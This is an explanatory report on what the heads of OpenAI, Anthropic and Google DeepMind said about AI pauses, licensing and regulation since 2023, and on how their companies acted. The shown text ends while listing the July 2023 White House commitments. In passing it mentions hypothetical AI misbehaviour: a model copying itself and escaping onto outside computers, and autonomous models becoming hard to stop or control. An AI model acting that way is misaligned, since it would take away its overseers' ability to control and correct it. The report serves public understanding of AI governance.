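# What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have said about AI safety and pauses since 2023, and what their companies did

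## The three leaders, their companies and how a statement can be checked against conduct

Sam Altman leads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023 all three men have warned that AI could cause human extinction and have asked governments to regulate it, while their companies kept building more capable systems. On 12 September 2026 all three backed a slower pace of development, a change that Berkowitz (2026) followed hour by hour in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

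Comparing the leaders' words with their companies' conduct takes some care, because a leader may not control what he is talking about, and much of what sounds like a promise is not one when read closely.

### Some vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips, then release it to customers or keep it for their own use.

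A pause is a halt to training or releasing more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing means improving capabilities more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work and outside checks can keep up. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters because a leader can reject a pause and favour pacing without contradicting himself. The September calls were for pacing. Berkowitz contrasts them with Senator Bernie Sanders' push to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

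Licensing requires a company to get government permission before it trains or releases certain models. Preemption is a federal law's power to block or override state laws on the same subject. Preemption is the term newcomers are most likely to misunderstand, because a company can sincerely say it supports a federal AI law and still end up with less regulation if that law is milder than the state laws it displaces.

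A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, usually to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Incident response is how a company detects, stops and reports a problem when a model causes or nearly causes harm, and how it corrects the cause. A company can do some of these steps well and others badly, for example by stopping a model quickly but reporting the problem late.

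### Who decides at OpenAI

Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and reorganised both in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new arrangement. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission. The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares in the business, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

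On paper, the Foundation has tight control over safety. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original restructuring plan, the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) says the most important concession obtained by the attorneys general of California and Delaware is that the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions.

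It is unclear whether anyone would use these powers against Altman. The two boards have almost the same members, and Altman sits on both. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as people who largely defer to him. In the one real test of the board's power over him, in 2023, the board removed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) still used that upheaval as a point of comparison three years later. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021 and went on to test frontier models for the US government. He has no vote on the board of the business.

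### Who decides at Anthropic

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, led research at OpenAI before he and six colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. The company had taken its first formal step towards a stock market listing by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). It listed that November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

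The listing changed who holds power. Anthropic's leaders had never before had extra votes, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted while the plan was still in preparation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains what the company settled on. Two single shares matter, and neither pays its holder anything:

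- The seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the split among public shareholders. It lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds another share, with which it elects a majority of the board. This one has no end date.

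Amodei cannot decide a shareholder vote alone, but he and three other founders can together. Outside investors have almost no say, so Anthropic could not easily claim that its public shareholders forced it to drop a safety promise. The trust is harder to judge. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

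### Who decides at Google

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (Gizmodo, *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*), and Google later bought it. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he made or signed most of the statements relevant here. On 5 August 2026, he gave up that title to become chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

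Pichai and Hassabis explained the change in their messages to staff, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, oversees Gemini's development, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Hassabis has handed over day-to-day operations. He advises, works on what he calls strategic and global questions about highly capable AI, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

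Even before August, Hassabis answered to Pichai. He does not sit on Alphabet's board. The ten nominees in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) include Pichai and the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, but not Hassabis. Page and Brin together control just over half the shareholder votes. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, rather than Hassabis, runs Google's lobbying and oversees its dealings with governments around the world, according to Google's *Kent Walker*. Walker also became chair of Google's internal AI Responsibility Council, according to GASA's *Kent Walker*, a speaker's biography.

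This makes Google harder to judge than OpenAI or Anthropic. When Altman or Amodei calls for a law and his company lobbies against it, he should explain the discrepancy. When Hassabis calls for something and Google does the opposite, the most likely explanation may be that nobody who runs Google had agreed with him. He endorsed a slower pace five weeks after he gave up operational control, and in the August announcement Pichai had told the same laboratory that it must "continue to move fast". A fair test of Google has to look for what Pichai, Walker or a published company policy committed it to, and treat Hassabis's statements as evidence of his own views.

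### Sorting the statement

Public statements about AI safety come in four kinds, and each answers to different evidence.

A belief is a claim about how things are or ought to be, such as Altman's statement in a September post that "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". A leader's conduct can conflict with a belief he has stated, but he can't break it the way he could break a promise.

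A leader who asks government to act, for example by requiring licences, has not promised to act himself in the meantime. His request can be checked against whether his company supported or opposed bills that would have done what he asked.

A promise is a statement about what the speaker or the company will do. Altman came close to making one the same September weekend, when he told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

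A conditional promise takes effect only if something happens first. The important example is the conditional pause, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger level before the required safeguards exist. Companies make these promises in their safety policies, where they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

Most speeches and essays mix all four, often within a paragraph, so they have to be sorted sentence by sentence. Where a sentence is ambiguous, the weaker reading is fairer, because it is too easy to read "we should" as "we will" and then accuse the speaker of breaking a promise they never made.

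### Finding the action that bears on it

Once the statement is sorted, the next step is to name the action that would count for or against it, preferably before looking at what the company did. Otherwise almost any conduct can seem to confirm it.

A company's position on a named bill is a much better check on its statements than the amount it spends on lobbying. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, puts federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 at about $6.5 million for Google, $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, while Google's was about the same as in earlier years. These totals do not show what the companies lobbied for. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) points out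 that some AI companies favour more oversight, so a rising total could mean a harder push for rules or against them. The totals may also be incomplete. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that Google had used a little-known legal method to leave its executives' lobbying out of its federal disclosures.

An action can be checked against a statement only if it came after the statement, while the promise still stood and the speaker held the relevant job (for Hassabis, the cutoff is 5 August 2026). If the promise was conditional, the condition must also have been met. A company that promised to stop at a danger level it set itself, but has never reached that level, can't be said to have kept the promise, because it hasn't had to stop.

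An action that fits a promise shows that the company kept it, but does not by itself show why. A company might delay a model because of safety tests, because the model was behind schedule, or because a rival's was better. OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026 may have been about safety work, as Altman said, but companies also put off share sales when the market is poor or their accounts are not ready.

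Only promises and conditional promises can earn a verdict. There are five:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, in full and on time |
| Partly kept | It did some of what it promised, or did it late |
| Broken | It acted against the promise while the promise stood, or let the deadline pass |
| Openly revised | It announced a change to the promise before acting against the old wording |
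| Not yet tested | The deadline or the condition has not arrived |

Altman's statement about the share sale is "not yet tested" until the end of December 2026. Readers will argue most about the verdict "openly revised". Openly revising a promise is more honest than quietly breaking it, and companies do learn things that make an old commitment look foolish. But a promise offers little protection if its maker can rewrite it, even openly, as soon as it becomes inconvenient. It therefore matters whether the revision came years before the promise would have required any sacrifice or only the month before.

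### A worked example

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, each with his title as chief executive.

This statement expresses a belief, and perhaps faintly implies a request in the words "global priority". It names no law, deadline or company action, so the companies' conduct can't be checked against it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all went on training more capable models, which broke no commitment because nobody had promised to stop.

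Someone who builds a technology they think might kill everyone should explain why. One explanation is that others would build it anyway with less care, so it is better for careful people to be at the front. A less flattering one is that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and requires no sacrifice. The signature is equally consistent with both explanations, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

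### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that shows intent because someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by taking it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants. An employer can learn something about applicants' ability from a qualification, even if the course taught nothing useful, so long as less able people find it much harder to get. An action that is equally easy for everyone, or equally ruinous, can't be used to tell people apart.

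An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a leader means what he says about danger. A leader gives up nothing by signing a declaration, so suppose 90% of sincere leaders would sign one and 80% of insincere leaders would too. After seeing the signature, the observer should raise the chance of sincerity only slightly, to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Now suppose the leader instead holds back a profitable model for six months, which 40% of sincere leaders would do but only 5% of insincere ones. The observer should then raise the chance from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

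If the leader does not hold the model back, the same calculation lowers the chance that he is sincere only to about 39%, because on these numbers most sincere leaders would not have held it back either. They might think that a company which slows down alone hands its lead to a rival. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, did not allow for this when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their calls were a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. It is reasonable to ask the companies for a sacrifice, but the dare is too strict as a test of sincerity, since a leader can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. However, that excuse covers only actions that would make a company lose the race. Supporting a bill that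 binds every competitor equally, letting outside testers in, or reporting an accident promptly would set a company back much less, and a leader who will not do those things either has a harder time blaming his rivals.

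## What the three leaders said in 2023 about pauses, safety rules and government

The excuse that no company can slow down alone dates to at least the spring of 2023, when thousands of researchers and public figures asked the AI companies to pause and the leading ones declined. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis spent much of that year explaining what they wanted instead. They made very few promises, but some of their requests to governments were specific enough to check later.

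### Two early warnings

In a TIME profile published in January 2023, Hassabis warned against the software industry's habit of releasing products first and fixing them afterwards. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing an old Facebook motto. He likened some AI developers to experimenters who don't realise that they are holding dangerous material. The profile came out six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before the release, so Hassabis was not reacting to ChatGPT's success.

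Hassabis had worried about AI's long-term consequences for years. Alan Eustace, who led Google's scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis raised them in their first conversation. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. Hassabis said he had turned down more money from Facebook, partly because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical red lines.

It is unclear how much force those red lines had inside Google. When TIME asked Hassabis whether the independent ethics board rumoured to have come with the sale existed, he said it was "all confidential". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, would not say what would happen if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, only that it had not come up yet. In 2021, Alphabet had reportedly ended years of talks about an independent legal structure for DeepMind. Hassabis gave his side to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The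 Infinity Machine*, which *WilliamKiely's Shortform* excerpts at length. He had come to think that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that a safety charter written years ahead would draw its lines in the wrong places. He decided instead to earn Google's trust and a say in its decisions, which may have been realistic but left outsiders with nothing to check.

The TIME profile also includes an example of a cautious laboratory giving way to competition. In early 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, research showing that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous companies. DeepMind went ahead partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". This argument is reasonable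 when it is true, but if every developer makes it, none will withhold research.

In February, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's essay on how the company would approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. The essay mostly argues for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people can learn from mistakes and write regulations while the stakes are low. It argues that a laboratory that kept everything back until the end would have only one chance to get it right. Altman wrote that OpenAI would nonetheless "operate as if these risks are existential".

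Altman also wrote in the essay that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the world needed public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model. He wanted governments to have insight into the largest training runs. He expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". He wrote that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training began, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

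None of this commits OpenAI to slow down, because the essay doesn't specify what would show that the point had arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared it to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is right about the missing trigger but a little hard on Altman, since burning oil was already causing damage and GPT-3 posed no imminent threat to life. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, the next month.

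### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, responded to Altman's "at some point" in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023): "We agree. That point is now." The letter was dated 22 March and became public a week later.

The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts should jointly write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols should ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories could not put the pause in place quickly, the letter said, governments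 "should step in and institute a moratorium".

The pause proposed in the letter would have let companies keep selling GPT-4 and making existing systems more accurate and reliable, though critics often described the letter as a call to stop AI. Separately from the pause, the letter called for government measures including new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

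But the letter had gaps. Fortune (2023) pointed out when the letter was released that it did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", a serious omission because a developer can improve a model by enlarging it, training it longer or connecting it to other software. Laboratories were supposed to write the protocols during the pause, but the letter did not require them to finish before resuming work after six months.

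The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By May, the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, and its list of prominent signatories included three DeepMind researchers. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the institute. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said that pranksters had added false names before publication and that it had since confirmed the prominent ones.

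Musk was a poor advocate for the pause. In June he said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," and explained that he had wanted to call for one on the record (Fortune, 2023). The next month he announced his own AI company, xAI.

### Why the leaders would not pause

Altman first told the *Wall Street Journal* that the letter was "preaching to the choir", because he said OpenAI had been talking about these problems the loudest and for the longest, the Butler Eagle reported. On 13 April, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video that the letter "is missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Fox News reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and said OpenAI had studied GPT-4's safety for more than six months between finishing its training and releasing it.

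Altman also pointed out a mistake in an earlier draft of the letter, which claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, and he called the letter "sort of silly" for that reason. He added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

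This last point is the best in his reply. In late March OpenAI had given GPT-4 a plug-in for browsing the internet, and a model that can act on the web may do more harm than a somewhat larger one that can't. A pause on training more powerful models would still have allowed the plug-in. But this objection implies that the letter's proposed pause was too narrow. Altman could have responded by saying where a pause was needed, but he didn't.

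Altman's statements about GPT-5 make the refusal to sign look even stranger. At his Senate hearing on 16 May, he said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). That period ran to mid-November, while the letter's pause could have ended in late September if everyone had begun it in late March. So by Altman's account, OpenAI expected to go without a GPT-5 training run for longer than the letter's minimum. (It released GPT-5 in August 2025.) This doesn't show that OpenAI effectively paused, because Altman was describing a plan rather than making a promise, and other models could also have crossed the letter's vague limit. But it does suggest that signing might have disrupted OpenAI's plans less than people assumed.

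A ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt Google more, because Google could have caught up with OpenAI but not overtaken it. Google was building Gemini, which The Decoder expected to become the company's most powerful system by the end of the year. No Google executive seems to have made this objection publicly, but any rival of OpenAI had reason to notice the disadvantage.

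Pichai answered for Google within days. The hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked him why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, reports that he replied by asking what stopping would mean if other companies carried on. "There is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved," Pichai said. He thought the spirit of the letter was good and that AI was too important to go unregulated or to be regulated badly.

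Pichai's reason for not pausing was, in effect, that governments had not required companies to pause. That is a sound reason for Google not to stop alone, but it is a weaker answer to the letter, which had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one. Pichai supported regulation in general but not that moratorium.

Hassabis did not sign either. *The Infinity Machine*, published three years later, gives his reasons, which may be tidier than what he thought at the time. Some were practical. He doubted that anyone except the signatories would have stopped. He thought a useful pause would have to cover the whole world, including China, and he could not see who would monitor it.

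His other argument is more interesting, because it holds that a pause might leave the world worse off. He asked Mallaby to imagine a moratorium of ten years:

1. Developers stop advancing AI, but chips and data centres go on getting better.
2. When the moratorium ends, far more people can afford the computing power to train a dangerous model.
3. The race then involves a crowd of unknown developers, where before it had involved a few leading laboratories whose heads all knew one another.

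Researchers often call this build-up of unused computing power an overhang. The mechanism is plausible, but the letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and chips don't improve much in six months. Even for a ten-year pause, the argument assumes that companies would keep paying for better AI chips when nobody could use them to train better AI. Some would, for games, scientific work and running existing models, though surely not at the same rate. Hassabis's practical objections are stronger, and in 2023 nobody had a good answer to them. Later that year Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, made much the same point from the other side of the debate. He said that political leaders needed the technical and legal means to halt AI development when it became dangerous, and that neither yet existed.

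Amodei also refused to sign, according to Mallaby, but he seems to have said nothing publicly about the letter that spring. He discussed pausing in October, on The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), while explaining Anthropic's new safety policy. Under that policy, the company would stop training only if a model reached a stated level of danger. He described two extremes, building and releasing as fast as possible or stopping altogether, either indefinitely or for a fixed period. He had some sympathy for stopping, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". In 2026 he still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

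Someone could refuse to sign and still take the danger seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, also refused, because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted governments to ban frontier AI development outright and, if necessary, to destroy rogue data centres with airstrikes.

### Altman's plan for government

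On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators, a line that Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* recalled a year later. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman had three ready:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
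- The agency would set safety standards, with tests for specific dangerous abilities. One of Altman's examples was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
- Independent experts would audit models against those standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

At the same hearing, Altman gave a better objection to the pause letter than he had in April. He asked what everyone would do after stopping for six months, and whether they would then stop for another six. He preferred standards that a model had to meet. His objection addressed the letter's weakest point, which was that it set a length for the pause but no condition for ending it. His preference for standards, backed by a regulator, also implied that OpenAI should support bills to create them.

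Six days later, Altman set out the international part of the plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with two of the company's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even AGI. It says that within ten years, AI systems could conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

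The essay suggests two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up one project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Such a limit is a form of pacing, so OpenAI had put the idea in writing more than three years before Altman joined the September 2026 call for it.

In February Altman had written of limiting the growth of computing power, but by May he was writing of a limit on capability. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters. But Chinchilla had just shown that a developer can get a more capable model from the same computing power by training it differently, so limiting computing power alone won't fully limit capability. Limiting capability directly avoids that problem but requires a way to measure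 it, and the May essay doesn't include one.

To enforce the limit, OpenAI proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would cover any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. The essay suggested that companies could begin following the rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then make them binding before an international body existed.

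OpenAI wanted no licences or audits of this kind below the threshold, for companies or for open-source projects. It placed the AI of 2023 below that threshold, writing in the essay that the risks of "today's systems" seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. So OpenAI was asking for strict oversight of products it did not yet sell. That position is defensible, since heavy rules for harmless software would waste effort and crush small developers. But it also meant that the company could fully support the regime without changing anything that year. Over the same period, OpenAI was lobbying European officials to soften the law they were writing.

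In the essay, OpenAI's founders also explained why the company would not simply stop. They expected enormous benefits, and they thought prevention would fail because the technology was getting cheaper each year, more groups were building it, and stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime". Yet an agency that tracked computing power and inspected every large effort in the world would be a considerable part of such a regime. The founders presumably thought it feasible to watch a few giant projects but not everyone. If so, a temporary halt by those few projects should also have been feasible, at least while they remained so far ahead.

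Google did not want the new agency that Altman proposed, and in June it told the US Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, guided by a central standards body, to a "Department of AI". Its researchers were closer to OpenAI's position on outside checks. In May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led a paper proposing that companies share their internal risk assessments with regulators, other laboratories and scientists, and that outside experts help test models before release. Fortune (2023) reported that Shevlane wanted outsiders involved partly to check developers' own safety claims. The paper gave the researchers' views, which Google had not adopted as policy.

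### Why they signed the extinction statement

None of the three leaders signed the March letter, but all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on 30 May. Fortune (2023) noted the irony that Altman had criticized the longer letter for lacking nuance and then signed a 22-word statement with hardly any. The simplest explanation is that the May statement required nothing of the companies, whereas the March letter called on them to pause some of their work.

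Hassabis told Mallaby he had thought long and hard about signing, and would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits. He said he signed to answer people who claimed there was no danger at all, and he named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun was sure that a safe way to build AI existed and that developers would therefore use it. Hassabis agreed that such a way might exist, but said that nobody yet knew what it was, and that even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop others from building AI unsafely.

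He said the risk was "nonzero", on an unknown timescale, and did not claim to know the odds. He wanted governments and the public to treat it as a proper subject for debate, and the statement seems to have achieved that modest aim. About 350 people signed at first, though Meta's leaders did not. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had recently left Google to speak freely about the danger. It became hard to dismiss the worry as fringe.

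### Amodei's timetable

Amodei was the most precise of the three about dates. In a July interview before an audience, transcribed in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described his advice to the White House and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister: "Don't regulate what's happening now." He said robust regulation would take about two years, so governments should work out where AI would be by then and aim for that. He also advised them to develop the science of measuring harm, because a tester can ask a model a million questions without discovering that the next one would have produced something dangerous.

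He sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present. In a couple of years, models that were good at science, engineering and biology would let people do "very bad things" they could not do before. Later, models that act for themselves might become hard to stop or control, which at the extreme could threaten human existence. Asked whether he was an optimist, he guessed that things would go really well but put the chance that "this will go wrong" at perhaps 10% or 20%. He was answering a broad question about the technology as a whole, and "wrong" could include outcomes far less severe than extinction, though people sometimes quote the figure as his estimate of extinction risk.

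On 25 July, four days after the companies made voluntary safety pledges at the White House, Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Altman. He devoted much of his time to biological weapons. Making one involves steps that are hard to learn from textbooks or a web search, which protects the public. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to find out whether AI could supply those steps. It found that models could supply some of them, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that models could supply all of them within two to three years, which would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

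He recommended that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the finished models on companies' servers, which a thief could copy. He also said new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and national security experts. Finally, he said the government should pay for research into measurement, because the tests would not mean much without it.

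The credibility of the "two to three years" forecast depends on how well one can extend a trend. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, Amodei said that nobody really knew why AI became more intelligent as developers added computing power and data, calling it "almost entirely an empirical fact." The trend had held for years, so it was reasonable to extend it, but without an explanation for it, forecasters should expect surprises in either direction. The forecast was still usefully specific, since it put the danger between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

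The timetable was also awkward for Anthropic's business. If strong rules took two years and the danger might arrive in two or three, governments had almost no time to spare, and slowing development would have been the obvious way to give them more. Amodei asked the Senate for tests and security, but not for more time.

### Hassabis and the climate panel

In October, days before the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Hassabis repeated his January warning to an audience in Toronto. He said the industry should follow the scientific method and avoid "the typical Silicon Valley thing", according to the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023).

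He told the *Guardian* that week that governments should treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and should not take as long to coordinate a response. He wanted them to begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body in which scientists assess research and report to governments. He hoped this would be followed by an international laboratory for AI safety research, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. He said there might one day also be an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems.

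Altman and Hassabis had the same kind of inspectorate in mind, but OpenAI's essay started from it and Hassabis put it last. His order has some merit, because inspectors need to know what to look for, and in 2023 researchers disagreed about which tests of an AI system were meaningful. But a panel like the IPCC was an odd first step if, as Hassabis said, slow coordination was the mistake to avoid. Such a panel can't inspect a company or stop a training run, and global emissions kept rising for decades after the IPCC published its first report in 1990.

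### The positions side by side

The table gives each man's stated position in 2023; Hassabis's is his own and not Google's.

| | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | Rejected the letter's six months; floated an agreed yearly limit on capability growth | Had some sympathy, but said stopping made little sense | Refused to sign; later said a pause would not help and could do harm |
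| Licensing | Asked for it above a capability threshold, through a new agency | Asked for compulsory tests before release, which comes close to it | Made no specific proposal in these statements |
| International bodies | An inspectorate like the IAEA for the most powerful systems | None among his Senate recommendations | A scientific panel, then a research centre, then perhaps an inspectorate |
| Incident reporting | Wanted standards for withdrawing a model; no duty to report accidents among his three Senate proposals | Wanted harms measured before release; no reporting duty among his Senate recommendations | Wanted expert reports on AI risk in general, not on particular accidents |

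The three leaders talked at length about catastrophe and about tests that might prevent it, but said much less about incident reporting: whom a company should tell, and how soon, if one of its own models did something dangerous. Airlines and nuclear plants have had such duties for decades, and a reporting rule would not have required anyone to slow down.

### The charge that it was marketing

Some critics thought the warnings were publicity. The pause letter's first footnote cited research by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who responded within days that the letter spread fear and hype about imagined digital minds and distracted from harm companies were already doing. They were criticizing the letter's signatories, but the criticism applied more strongly to executives selling AI systems.

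At the end of October, LeCun more pointedly accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control AI. This is a charge of regulatory capture, and evidence for it would be proposals for rules that established companies could afford to follow and newcomers could not. A licence might well be such a rule. The three would have had no need to propose any rules if their warnings were only advertising. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, because Meta gave away models that other people could run and modify, and strict licensing would have threatened that.

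Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said, and that it was better to start discussing how to regulate very powerful AI before it arrived. He told Mallaby that he too disliked the atmosphere around AI, which he compared to a gold rush and called "kind of vulgar". In its February essay, OpenAI had already written of those who thought the risks were fictitious that "we would be delighted if they turn out to be right".

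The history is better evidence than assurances of that kind. Hassabis raised the dangers with Google in 2013, when DeepMind had a program that played *Breakout* but no chatbot to promote. Bengio and Russell had no leading AI company to promote, and they signed both the letter that asked for a pause and the statement that didn't. It is hard to believe that the fear itself was invented for publicity. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a person can fear a technology and also favour rules that suit his own company. OpenAI's proposal to exempt everything below a high threshold counts somewhat against that charge, since the burden would have fallen first on OpenAI and its largest rivals. But a small competitor that grew would eventually have needed the same licence, without the larger companies' lawyers or head start.

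## The promises companies made in July 2023 and how far they were kept

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The companies can fairly be judged on whether they kept these commitments, because they covered the companies' own conduct, whereas most of what Altman, Amodei and Hassabis said about safety that year was about what they believed or what governments should do. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of eight companies, including Nvidia and IBM. Apple joined in July 2024.

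### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. In short, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts try to make a model misbehave.
2. Work toward sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from hackers and disloyal employees.
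4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
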